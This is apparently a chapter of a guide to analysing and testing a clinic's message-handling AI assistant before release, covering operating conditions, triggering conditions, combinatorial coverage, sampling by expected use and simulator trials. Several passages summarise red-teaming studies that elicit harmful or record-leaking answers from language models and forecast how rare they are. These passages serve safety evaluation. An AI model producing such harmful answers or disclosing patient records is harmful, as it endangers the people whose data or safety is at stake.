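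### How the work is really done

The table also describes work as imagined, which may differ from work as done. Suppose the clinic's written procedure lets anyone book any free slot, but the receptionists always leave 11:40 open for a patient who turns up in pain. No one thinks of this as a rule, so it isn't in the description. The calendar shows 11:40 as free, so the assistant fills it with routine visits.

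Human Reliability reports a more serious case from research in intensive care units. When a drug was urgent and no doctor was available, experienced nurses sometimes gave it without a prescription, against hospital rules. The researchers suggested a system in which the nurse would record the drug and a doctor would review it immediately. The nurses replied that this was impossible, because managers who learned of the practice would forbid it more strictly. The account is a consultant's recollection and gives no figures on how often nurses did this, but it shows why an analyst may not learn of such practices from a manager.

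The National Academies committee considers field observation and interviews the best ways to learn about the conditions of use. An analyst who sits at the front desk for three days may see a receptionist refuse to book the 11:40 slot. The analyst probably won't see a snowstorm, though, and people may follow the rules more closely while being watched. In an interview, the receptionist can explain what the slot is for and describe what happened when it snowed last winter. But she may not mention things she does out of habit or anything that could get her into trouble.

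Usage logs cover every day, including snowy ones. A year of calendar entries would show that the 11:40 slot nearly always stays empty until that morning. The logs don't show why, and they leave out phone calls, conversations at the nurse's door and patients who gave up writing. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes a mathematical method for deriving an operational design domain (ODD) solely from data. At the clinic, such data would predate the assistant and include only what somebody had recorded.

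Incident records include harm only if someone noticed it, connected it with the clinic and reported it. A patient who found no slot at 11:40 and went to hospital instead might appear only in the hospital's records. The National Academies committee wants users to record AI systems' unusual and unexpected behaviour as well as their errors, which would catch some problems before they hurt anyone.

Because these sources have different gaps, an analyst can learn a lot by comparing them. If the logs show that nobody books 11:40 in advance and the procedure doesn't mention it, she can ask why in the next interview.

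### What triggers a weakness

An assistant that fills the 11:40 slot creates a hazard without having a fault. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) addresses this kind of hazard in vehicles that have no fault but whose specification or abilities are inadequate. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns such a weakness into hazardous behaviour.

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. ("SOTIF" is short for the title of ISO 21448.) This weakness does no harm until the car comes up behind a slower one on a bend. At the clinic, the assistant might judge a message mainly by its opening. The trigger for that weakness would be a message that opens with a request for a new date and ends by mentioning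 that a dressing feels hot.

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) recommends adding only one triggering condition to the ODD at first, so that the cause of any hazard is easy to identify. This would work for the hot dressing case but would miss the closed Thursday case, which required several ordinary circumstances to occur together.

Estimating how often a trigger occurs is also difficult because it may be more likely in some situations than in others. ISO 21448 requires engineers to consider this, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. Suppose the clinic gets 600 messages a week, 30 of which ask to move a wound check, and 2 per cent of all messages end with a symptom. If the two were independent, an average of 0.6 messages a week would combine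 them (30 × 0.02). But patients with fresh wounds have more symptoms to report. If 20 per cent of those 30 messages end with a symptom, six messages a week combine the two, ten times as many.

Misuse can be a trigger too. ISO 21448 includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. The 2021 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* gives an example of an excluded action, in which a driver uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. The clinic's analysis should include the patient who writes "chest pain" to be seen sooner about a rash, even though this rule would allow the clinic to leave her out. Her false alarm takes the nurse's attention away from other patients, and the clinic's own arrangements give her a reason to exaggerate.

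### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. At the clinic, an ordinary request that the assistant handles correctly is known and not hazardous. The hot dressing scenario is known and hazardous. The closed Thursday scenario is also hazardous, and it was unknown until an analyst wrote it down. An odd signature that the assistant would read correctly, but that nobody has thought to try, is unknown and not hazardous.

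Engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for unknown ones and argue, from statistical evidence, that the risk from those still undiscovered is low enough. Finding more scenarios is not enough to support that argument. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the size of each group in the standard's diagram represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. If the clinic knows of 40 hazardous scenarios that each occur once in ten years, it can expect four such events a year, whereas a single unknown scenario that occurs every week would cause 52.

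The 2023 review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* counts 16 methods in ISO 21448 for evaluating the remaining risk. Carmakers can drive test vehicles for long periods and compare the results with traffic statistics. But before release, the clinic has no record of the assistant in ordinary use, so it has a much weaker basis for any claim about unknown scenarios.

### From a sentence to a test

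An analyst can discuss "a patient mentions a symptom while asking for a new date" with the receptionists, but she can't run it as a test until she has filled in the details. Menzel and colleagues (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, a logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. The road example below comes from *SceML* (2021), which describes a tool for modelling scenarios:

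| Level | At a junction | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A car turns right while a bicycle crosses the street | After a public holiday, a patient asks to move her wound check and mentions a symptom |
| Logical | Lane width 2.5–3.5 m; car 1.0–2.0 m/s; bicycle 0.8–1.2 m/s | 100–400 messages waiting; one or two receptionists; symptom in sentence 1–5; visit moves by 1–7 days; surgery 2–14 days ago |
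| Concrete | Lane width 3.0 m; car 1.3 m/s; bicycle 1.0 m/s | 300 messages; one receptionist; symptom in sentence 5; visit moves by six days; surgery five days ago |

The clinic's ranges allow 3,640 concrete scenarios (4 × 2 × 5 × 7 × 13) if the backlog varies in steps of 100 and everything else in steps of one, so the analyst will have to choose a sample.

Even a concrete scenario in this table doesn't specify the patient's exact words. "The dressing feels hot" and "it's a bit warm under there, but my husband says it's nothing" can both be the fifth sentence, and the assistant may treat them differently. An analyst can't vary wording in regular steps, as she can lane width. Researchers on automated driving have a milder version of this problem. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that are concrete in their attributes from those that are concrete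 down to the vehicles' trajectories. In the clinic's scenarios, the full text of the message corresponds to the trajectory, so each test has to include it. The analyst should also write several versions of the message for each set of values, preferably based on how real patients write.

### Conditions as fields in a hazard table

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extends the ODD from cars to AI systems in general. She proposes five categories of operating conditions: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm arises (the "vector"), legally protected characteristics such as age or race, and the organisation's assets. Each category becomes a field in a hazard table, so the analyst has to consider it for every entry. Here is one of Khlaaf's examples, turned on its side, with an invented entry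 for the clinic:

| Field | Khlaaf's example | The clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design, model training | System design, sorting of messages |
| Hazard description | The training data do not properly represent some groups of people | The assistant overlooks symptoms described in unusual English |
| Trigger event | Someone uses a skin cancer classifier on non-white skin | A patient who is learning English writes that her cut "is boiling" |
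| Application | Human health | Human health |
| People | End user | End user |
| Vector | Training data | Input data |
| Protected characteristic | Race | Language |
| Assets | Data | None |
| Potential effect | The classifier is more likely to miss a cancer | An infection goes untreated |

Khlaaf's complete form also has fields for remedies and a risk score. The field for protected characteristics is the most useful addition for the clinic, because the clinic's own table lists only "written English" and does not distinguish fluent writers from beginners. The category of people includes nine roles for a person in the loop, such as correcting errors, being accountable or adding friction. The clinic has never decided which of these roles it expects the receptionist who approves cancellations to fill.

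Khlaaf's approach also has weaknesses. Leveson and Thomas would class both hazard descriptions above as causes rather than hazards. The five categories have no obvious place for workload, interruptions or time of day, although Khlaaf invites users to add their own categories. She also asks assessors to go through all the categories and their interactions. Even for a single application, her eight kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of assets make 1,064 combinations, before assessors consider the vector. Her work is a position paper, and she does not report a trial in which the table helped anyone find more hazards.

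### Whether a description can bound an assistant

A sceptic could object that this method relies on a false comparison between assistants and cars. A car encounters a limited range of physical conditions, but people can write anything to an assistant built on a general-purpose model. No finite list can cover everything they might write, and a tidy table may give the clinic false confidence.

Khlaaf partly agrees. She argues that without defined operating conditions, general models have too many possible uses for a safety evaluation to be tractable. She proposes assessing each use separately, just as aviation authorities certify specific aircraft designs and have no procedure for a generic vehicle. The analysis would then describe only the clinic's assistant, not the general model. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) similarly separates general-purpose agents, such as the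 coding tool Claude Code, from agents built for a single domain. But the clinic's patients can still write anything, so a narrower product does not fully answer the objection.

One way to limit the consequences is to restrict what the assistant can do, whatever people write to it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that help run computer networks, focuses on what the model may observe, which tools it may call and which checks it must pass. An analyst can list all of these. The clinic's assistant can't open clinical notes, so no message can trick it into revealing them. But these limits don't prevent harm from a permitted action, such as moving the wound check by six days, or from inaction, such as failing to flag an urgent message.

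The clinic can also describe the task instead of the input. If the assistant handles requests for a new date and passes everything else to a person, the clinic doesn't need to list every possible message. But the assistant then has to decide which messages are requests for a new date, and the message about the hot dressing is both such a request and a report of a symptom. Broad descriptions also cover a lot. Under ISO 34503, including a general condition in an ODD includes every predefined condition under it. By the same logic, a clinic that writes "English" is claiming that the assistant copes with sarcasm, dictation errors and beginners' English.

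Finally, the clinic can watch for use outside the description. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes that an agent's control system estimate the probability that the current situation is outside the ODD and use it to set safety margins. A fixed rule would then block any plan that leaves the ODD and trigger a fallback if the agent is already outside. The clinic can monitor conditions that software can recognise, such as a Portuguese message or the 201st message of the day. ISO 34503 calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, so the analyst should test the assistant with both before release. A patient who plays down her symptoms is harder to detect, because her message looks like the ones the assistant was built for.

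The fallback can cause its own problems. A car that leaves its ODD can often stop at the side of the road, but patients keep writing to the clinic after the assistant reaches its limits. On the morning after the holiday, with 300 messages and one receptionist, the assistant stops rescheduling visits, as planned. If 100 messages ask for a new date and each takes three minutes, the receptionist has five extra hours of work on one of the busiest days of the year. The clinic could tell these patients that their requests will wait until the next day, but only after someone has checked the messages for urgent problems such as a hot dressing.

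## Choosing which scenarios to examine

The clinic's description of its conditions allows far more scenarios than anyone can run. Just one request, to move a wound check, has 3,640 concrete versions before the analyst varies the wording. If she has time for a few hundred tests, which ones she chooses should depend on what she wants to find out.

### Three aims that need different tests

An analyst may want to discover hazards that nobody has thought of, estimate how often a known failure will occur, or find out how bad the worst cases are. No single set of tests serves all three aims well. Suppose she is testing an assistant that answers patients' messages to a clinic. If she draws 200 messages at random from last year's inbox, the assistant's error rate on them is a fair estimate of its error rate on similar messages in future, but she will probably discover little because most of them are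 routine requests. If she instead writes 200 messages that are as strange and varied as possible, she will discover more, but she cannot use an error rate of 15 per cent on those messages to estimate how many errors the clinic should expect in a week. She could also rewrite one message until the assistant reveals another patient's details, which would show that this can happen, but perhaps only in reply to a message that no patient would ever send.

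Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares discovering faults to driving lessons and estimating reliability to a driving test. An instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres that the learner finds hard, so counting mistakes during lessons would be a poor way to predict how the learner drives to work. An examiner instead follows a protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving.

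The number of faults or hazardous scenarios is a poor measure of risk. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM programs, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search for the worst cases can turn up behaviour too rare ever to occur in use, and can also miss real dangers by looking in the wrong place.

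### Covering combinations of conditions

The closed Thursday required several ordinary circumstances to occur together, so an analyst looking for hazards needs to test combinations. If she chooses six conditions from the clinic's description, such as workload and language, and gives each four values, there are 4,096 combinations (4⁶), which is too many if a person has to judge each result.

She can cover every pair of values with far fewer tests. Any two conditions have 16 pairs of values (4 × 4), and a single test contains only one of them, so she needs at least 16 tests. The same tests can also cover pairs from the other conditions, because each test contains one pair for every two of the six conditions, or 15 pairs in all. Software testers call a set of tests that includes every pair at least once a covering array. Sixteen tests are enough for up to five conditions with four values each,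 and six conditions need a few more.

A smaller example has three conditions with two values each. Four tests cover every pair, instead of the eight needed for every combination:

| Test | Messages waiting | Receptionists in | Patient mentions the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Two | At the start |
| 2 | 100 | One | At the end |
| 3 | 300 | Two | At the end |
| 4 | 300 | One | At the start |

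None of the four tests combines 300 messages, one receptionist and a symptom at the end, as in the case of the hot dressing on the morning after the holiday. To be sure of including that case, the analyst has to cover every combination of values for every set of three conditions. With six conditions of four values each, that takes at least 64 tests (4³).

Whether testing every pair of settings is enough depends on how many conditions must coincide before a program fails. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports evidence from several kinds of software. For medical devices recalled in the United States, 109 reports gave enough detail to count the conditions. Testing every pair could have detected 97 per cent of these flaws, and the most complex flaw required four conditions. In early versions of a web browser and a web server,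 one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the documented failures, and no failure required more than six. But in some components of a program that planned a spacecraft's operations, testing pairs revealed only about half of the faults.

The medical figure may be too favourable. It excludes another 233 recalls that lacked the necessary detail, possibly in part because complicated failures are harder to describe. Still, the general pattern recurs in other software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls it the "interaction rule" and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors where strong assurance matters. For the clinic's six conditions, covering every combination of four takes at least 256 tests, and covering every combination of all six takes the full 4,096.

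### Whether the rule holds for language models

Kuhn and colleagues say their argument holds only if the variables have a small set of values and the software does not depend on complex sequences of events. Testers can usually meet the first condition by dividing a continuous range into classes and assuming that the program treats all values in a class alike. For example, they might treat any backlog between 250 and 350 messages as 300.

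The assumption is much weaker for wording. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format of a prompt, but not its meaning, altered LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was below one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst rewording. These models are old or small, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording, but the results are another reason to test several wordings of each message.

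The second condition fails whenever a problem develops over several messages, as when the patient asked twice for an earlier visit and then gave up. An array can include "third message in the conversation" as a value, but that doesn't specify what happened in the first two.

A language model can also pass a test by luck. If it mishandles a certain combination one time in ten, the analyst has to run the test 22 times for a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Doing this for 64 tests takes 1,408 runs.

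The guarantee also depends on how the analyst divides the conditions, a point that *M³-Test* (2026) makes about tests that alter images and questions together. Suppose she varies the symptom's position in a message and the strength of the patient's wording, with four values for each. If she treats these as two conditions, pair coverage does not guarantee that every combination of position and strength occurs on a busy day. Merging them into a single condition with 16 values does guarantee this, but she needs at least 64 tests instead of 16.

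The interaction rule comes from observing ordinary programs, and establishing it for language models would take a similar collection of failures traced to their conditions. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that researchers have used covering arrays in deep learning to make tests more diverse, but that these methods don't predict how combined changes affect a model's behaviour. For the clinic, an array is a good way to avoid forgetting a combination, but it gives little assurance about the combinations that pass.

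### Sampling by expected use

To estimate how often the assistant will fail, the analyst needs to know how the clinic will use it. An operational profile lists the kinds of use and the share of all use that each makes up. It therefore adds frequencies to the operational design domain, which lists only the conditions the assistant should handle. The overall failure rate is a weighted sum:

p = sum of (share of use × failure rate).

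Suppose 98 per cent of messages arrive during ordinary use, when the assistant fails on 0.1 per cent of them. The other 2 per cent arrive at shift handover, when one receptionist has left changes half finished and the next has not yet picked them up, and the assistant fails on 5 per cent of these. The overall rate is then

p = 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.098% + 0.1% = 0.198%.

With 600 messages a week, the clinic can expect a little over one failure a week, and about half of all failures will happen at handover. It could prevent nearly half of them by stopping the assistant from moving visits during those few minutes. An analyst who tested equal numbers of both kinds of message without weighting the results would estimate a failure rate of 2.55 per cent, almost 13 times too high.

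The rate depends on how the assistant is used as well as on the assistant itself, so a supplier's figure from another clinic may not apply. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with two sets of reading questions. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one and 55.2 per cent on the other. At those rates, a user whose questions were nine-tenths the easier kind would get about 87 per cent correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 59 per cent. The reliability of Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended much less on the mix.

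The clinic can estimate the shares from last year's messages, but a short log leaves them uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses systems of several language-model agents, uses a method that gives a range for each share. In effect, the analyst adds a few imaginary messages to the log and counts them all first as ordinary use and then as handover. If two of 100 logged messages came at handover and she adds two imaginary ones, the handover share lies between 2/102 and 4/102, or about 2 to 4 per cent. The overall failure rate is then between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent. A longer log would narrow the range but would not correct for patients who write differently once they know that software reads their messages.

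Like Leveson and Thomas, Khlaaf objects to treating software failures as random, since each has a definite cause in the design. Zhao agrees that design faults act systematically, but says the uncertainty comes from what users will ask next and what the assessor does not know about the program. That uncertainty justifies using a failure rate to predict how many failures the clinic will see. But the rate won't help anyone find the design flaw that causes them, which is Khlaaf's larger concern.

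### What 1,000 tests without a failure mean

Suppose the analyst draws 1,000 messages according to the profile and the assistant handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. This value of p is called the 95 per cent upper bound, and it is approximately three divided by the number of tests. At that rate, the assistant would fail on about 300 of the 100,000 messages the clinic would receive in a little over three years.

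Even this bound relies on assumptions that Zhao thinks assessors should justify. The tests have to be independent. If the analyst had a language model reword each of her 40 messages into 25 versions, and all versions of a message pass or fail together, she has in effect run only 40 tests, and the upper bound is about 7 per cent. She also has to recognise failures. If her reviewers overlook half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6 per cent. The bound also applies only to the version she tested, and the supplier replaces the language model a few times a year.

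Sampling also can't reliably detect very rare events. An event that occurs once in ten million uses has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million trials. Simulations of expected use have the same limit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes this about one that OpenAI uses. The clinic may not be concerned, since at 600 messages a week it would see such an event about once in 320 years. But if the supplier serves 5,000 clinics of this size, the event would happen about 16 times a year across all of them.

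### Testing rare cases more often than they occur

If the analyst draws 1,000 tests in proportion to use, only 20 will cover handover. Even if handover fails 5 per cent of the time, there is a 36 per cent chance that all 20 tests pass and she misses the source of half the failures. She can test handover more often than it occurs, as long as she multiplies each failure rate by its true share of use. With the rates above, the best division is about 120 handover tests and 880 ordinary ones, which reduces the margin of error by about a fifth. With 500 of each, the gain disappears because the estimate for ordinary use becomes too imprecise. She doesn't know the rates in advance, so she would need a small trial first to estimate them.

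This kind of oversampling with a correction is called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues apply it to a model's different answers to the same question. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

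Collecting 10,000 answers to every question is impractical. The researchers therefore altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, and collected answers from the altered version. They then weighted each answer to correct for the alteration. For example, an answer that the altered version is 1,000 times more likely to give than the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. The resulting estimates matched those from repeatedly sampling the original model, but required only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

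The method requires access to the model's internals, which the clinic does not have, though its supplier might. It also relies on a language model to judge which answers are harmful, and the weighting can't correct that judge's mistakes. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* presents a way to estimate rare behaviour without access to the internals, and tests it on twelve models. But the resulting probabilities apply only to a specified distribution of prompts, which may not resemble what patients write.

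*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) raises the more basic concern that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. The clinic's analyst would at least have to disconnect the assistant from real patients' addresses before trying to make it disclose records.

### Forecasting from the highest scores

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, tried to forecast rare failures without observing any. They noticed that a model's answer to a query is either harmful or not, but the probability of a harmful answer varies continuously, and an evaluator can measure how it rises towards the most dangerous queries.

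They convert each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten queries with the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these scores often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The researchers fit such a line and extend it to rarer queries. In terms of probabilities, this means that the exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time the rarity increases tenfold. With invented figures, it might halve:

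| Rarity of the query | Probability of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| One in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| One in 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

An evaluator who asked 1,000 questions would probably have seen no harmful answers, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 questions will get a harmful answer about one time in ten.

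Jones and colleagues tested the method by having a language model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and it was too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that extrapolated from all the scores did worse, and its forecasts were too low 72 per cent of the time.

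In these experiments, the requests used to make the forecast came from the same source as those used to check it. The experiments therefore test whether the method works for a larger number of requests, but not whether it works for new kinds of requests.

Later tests gave mixed results. Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst cases among unseen queries from their own probability estimates. But they had divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so nearly every "unseen" query was another rewording of a request they had already used to make the forecast.

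Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method of Jones and colleagues on real users' messages that were marked as toxic, taken from the public WildChat collection. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. According to their analysis, this can happen if the scores curve upwards beyond the range that the evaluator measured, or if actual use includes a rare and dangerous kind of message that the evaluation lacked. No forecaster can correct for the missing kind of message if the common messages carry little information about the rare ones. At the clinic, for example, scores from typed emails might reveal little about messages that patients dictate in a hurry.

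Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it until its worst scores follow the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and also made the model less likely to reveal the password. They trained only models of up to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and tested them on the kinds of tasks used in training. Kinds of messages that nobody has collected would still be a problem.

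Given errors of this size, a single figure for a rare event is misleading. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) recommend broad ranges, such as whole orders of magnitude, for events with little or no history. The supplier might then estimate that a record would be disclosed in between one in a million and one in 100,000 messages, and list the assumptions behind the estimate.

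### When to stop

An analyst measuring a failure rate can decide in advance what result she will accept. Zhao gives a hypothetical criterion for a customer service assistant: the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of serious failures must be below 2.5 per cent of conversations. If the conversations are independent, the assistant meets this criterion with no serious failures in 119 conversations, or with one in 188.

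She must not switch between these two plans partway through. If she aims for 119 conversations, sees one failure and then carries on to 188, the assistant has two chances to pass. An assistant that fails in exactly 2.5 per cent of conversations would pass about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5. If the supplier repairs the fault after the first failure, she is testing a changed assistant and has to start counting again.

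A search for the worst cases has no natural end, because an analyst who finds nothing may simply have searched badly. She can set a limit on the search and record how many attempts she made and which methods she used, so that others can judge how hard she tried.

When the aim is to discover hazards, the obvious rule is to stop once new scenarios reveal nothing new. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, makes this rule more precise by estimating the chance that the next scenario will reveal a new kind of problem. If 200 scenarios have revealed 40 kinds, ten of which appeared only once, that chance is about 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. But the estimate assumes that the next scenario comes from the same source as the others.

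Suppose the practice manager and the supplier's engineers wrote all 200 scenarios. They all picture patients who explain themselves clearly and an up-to-date calendar. They find nothing new in their last 50. A receptionist who works from a printed list could tell them about the closed Thursday in five minutes.

A second team helps only if it thinks differently from the first. If two teams each find 20 kinds of problem and 16 are the same, they have found 24 between them. A common estimate of the total multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which gives 25 (20 × 20 ÷ 16), so only one kind seems to be missing. This assumes that the second team is no more likely to find the problems the first team found than the ones it missed. But two teams of engineers with the same training will tend to find the same problems and miss the same ones, so the true total could be much higher. Similarly,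 Zhao argues that when people or models judge test results, their agreement cannot reveal a bias they share. If a language model has already drafted scenarios, a second copy of it is likely to have the same blind spots.

The analyst should therefore change the source of her scenarios before she stops. She could ask the receptionists and a few patients to write some, look up incidents with similar assistants, or apply guidewords if she has so far worked only from the control map. If the first 20 scenarios from a new source reveal several new problems, the earlier scenarios had stopped revealing them because of the limits of their source, and she should continue.

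## Playing scenarios out before release

A written scenario explains how a hot dressing might go unnoticed, but not whether it will. To find out, the analyst has to play the scenario out, and because she can't experiment on patients, some of what happens has to be fake. She can put real staff in front of an imitation clinic, have a language model play the calendar or the patient, or give the assistant messages that patients sent last year. Each method keeps different parts real:

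| | People in a simulator | Simulated tools and users | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Real, but aware of the exercise | A language model | A real person's past messages |
| Assistant | Real, or partly played by an experimenter | Real | Real |
| Tools | Imitated | A language model | Imitated, if the assistant needs any |
| Reaction to the assistant's reply | Real | Invented | None |
| Number of cases | Few | Many | Many |

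### Pilots and controllers in a simulator

HAIKU, a European project with 15 partners, developed AI assistants for six uses in aviation. It had held a first round of trials for all six by February 2024, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a summary in CORDIS, the EU's research database. Three of the assistants work closely with a pilot or a controller. They use narrower kinds of machine learning than language models, but the people in the trials, much like the clinic's receptionists, had to work with an assistant while doing something else.

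The first, described in *FOCUS* by Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, is an assistant for a pilot who flies alone and has just been startled. A sudden bang or flash can disrupt a pilot's thinking when he most needs it. The assistant tries to calm him with a green light that brightens and dims at the pace of slow breathing, and with a wristband that imitates a resting heartbeat. It also tracks his eyes and draws a box around any instrument he has neglected for too long. The prototype could not yet detect when a pilot was startled, so an experimenter did this instead.

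Five professional pilots tried it in an Airbus A320 simulator. In one scenario, lightning strikes the aircraft on its final approach and the automatic systems disconnect. In the other, cargo breaks loose just after take-off and the nose pitches up. All five flew the first scenario, but only three had time for the second. The lightning startled the pilots, as intended. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated how startled they were at 7.0 on average, compared with 3.7 for the cargo.

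The pilots were busy controlling the aircraft and had little attention left for the assistant. None of them noticed the heartbeat on the wrist, although they had felt it in training, and one pilot noticed the breathing light only in its last cycle. The red boxes around neglected instruments worked better. One pilot had missed a change of speed until the assistant pointed it out. But the eye tracker repeatedly failed to register that pilots were looking at certain instruments, so some boxes never went away. More boxes appeared around instruments that the pilots had in fact neglected, and the pilots found it hard to tell where to look first.

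Engineers could have found the fault in the eye tracker without a pilot, but they would have been much less likely to discover that a busy pilot doesn't feel a wristband. The pilots thought the assistant helped them keep track of the flight but were unsure whether it reduced the effects of the shock. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) is more positive, reporting that in two simulations FOCUS helped startled pilots quickly regain awareness and control. Duchevet and colleagues describe no flights without the assistant, so their trial can't show whether the pilots would have recovered just as quickly alone.

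HAIKU's other cockpit assistant helps pilots who have to change their route because of the weather or because their destination has become unavailable (dos Reis, Letouze and colleagues, 2024). In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues showed it to six airline pilots, who averaged about 9,000 flight hours. Without doing any flying, the pilots worked through an interactive mock-up of a flight from Marseille to Munich in four kinds of weather and said aloud what they were thinking.

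Hentati and colleagues compared three versions of the assistant and expected the more independent ones to improve the pilots' decisions. The simplest version offered three routes. The next offered a single route if the threat was minor, and the most independent offered two routes that balanced the pilot's priorities differently. The pilots rated the simplest version most useful and the single-route version least useful, although they decided fastest with the single route. The researchers think the pilots were often faster because they had fewer alternatives to consider, and that some may have accepted a route that was not the best for them.

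The clinic's receptionists also see one proposal at a time, so the clinic should not treat quick approvals as a sign that the proposals are good. A mock-up would not show how receptionists decide when there is a queue at the desk, either. Hentati and colleagues expect that time pressure would have changed how their pilots chose.

The third assistant is for control towers at airports with a single runway. It works out the order in which aircraft should land and take off, and shows each aircraft's place on the controller's screen. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, first drew a diagram of what the controller and the assistant each do as events unfold. They then used it to think through four scenarios:

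| Scenario | What the design needs |
|---|---|
| An aircraft speeds up, which changes the order | The assistant adapts if the controller disagrees with the new order |
| The connection fails, so the screen still shows the old order | The controller can always see whether the connection works |
| Aircraft from a flying school turn up unannounced | The assistant fits in aircraft that the controller enters by hand |
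| A new controller takes over while the order is changing | The handover checklist includes a short briefing on the assistant |

An analysis of this kind typically takes one to five days and requires no simulator. But it took a trial to discover that some participants missed the arrows that mark a change in the order. Kirwan and colleagues do not report how many people took part or how many missed the arrows. Their review team also went through a checklist of 160 questions, including whether the display makes it clear that a problem has been resolved. The team answered yes, adding that the arrows might need to be more noticeable, so a display can pass a checklist question even when some users misinterpret it.

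The missed arrows may matter more than the checklist suggests. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes a version in which the assistant carries out its change if the controller does nothing for a short time. A controller who overlooks the arrow would then have agreed to a new order without knowing it.

### What a few participants can reveal

CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reports a larger trial, in which 21 commercial pilots tried an assistant from a different project, JARVIS, in a cockpit simulator in or just before October 2025. But even five people can find common problems. If a problem affects one user in three, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of five participants will run into it. For a problem that affects one user in 20, the chance is 23 per cent.

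The clinic has the advantage of being able to test all three of its users, two receptionists and a nurse. They could spend one morning working with the assistant on a copy of the calendar and 300 test messages. The analyst would play patients phoning in, and at nine o'clock she would tell one receptionist that the nurse will be away on Thursday. If the receptionist prints the list and starts ringing the patients, the analyst will see the closed Thursday scenario happen at eleven.

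The analyst would not see breakdowns that take months to develop. A receptionist who has just met the assistant will read its drafts more carefully than one who has approved 400 good ones. The receptionist also knows that somebody is watching, and probably suspects that some of the messages are traps. The analyst can make the session duller by including mostly routine messages, but then each scenario she wants to see takes more of the staff's time.

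### A model in place of the tools

An analyst can't rely on people to play out thousands of scenarios. The assistant also needs tools to use, such as a calendar and an outbox, and building a realistic copy of each one is slow. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, which avoids building these copies by using a second language model to simulate the tools.

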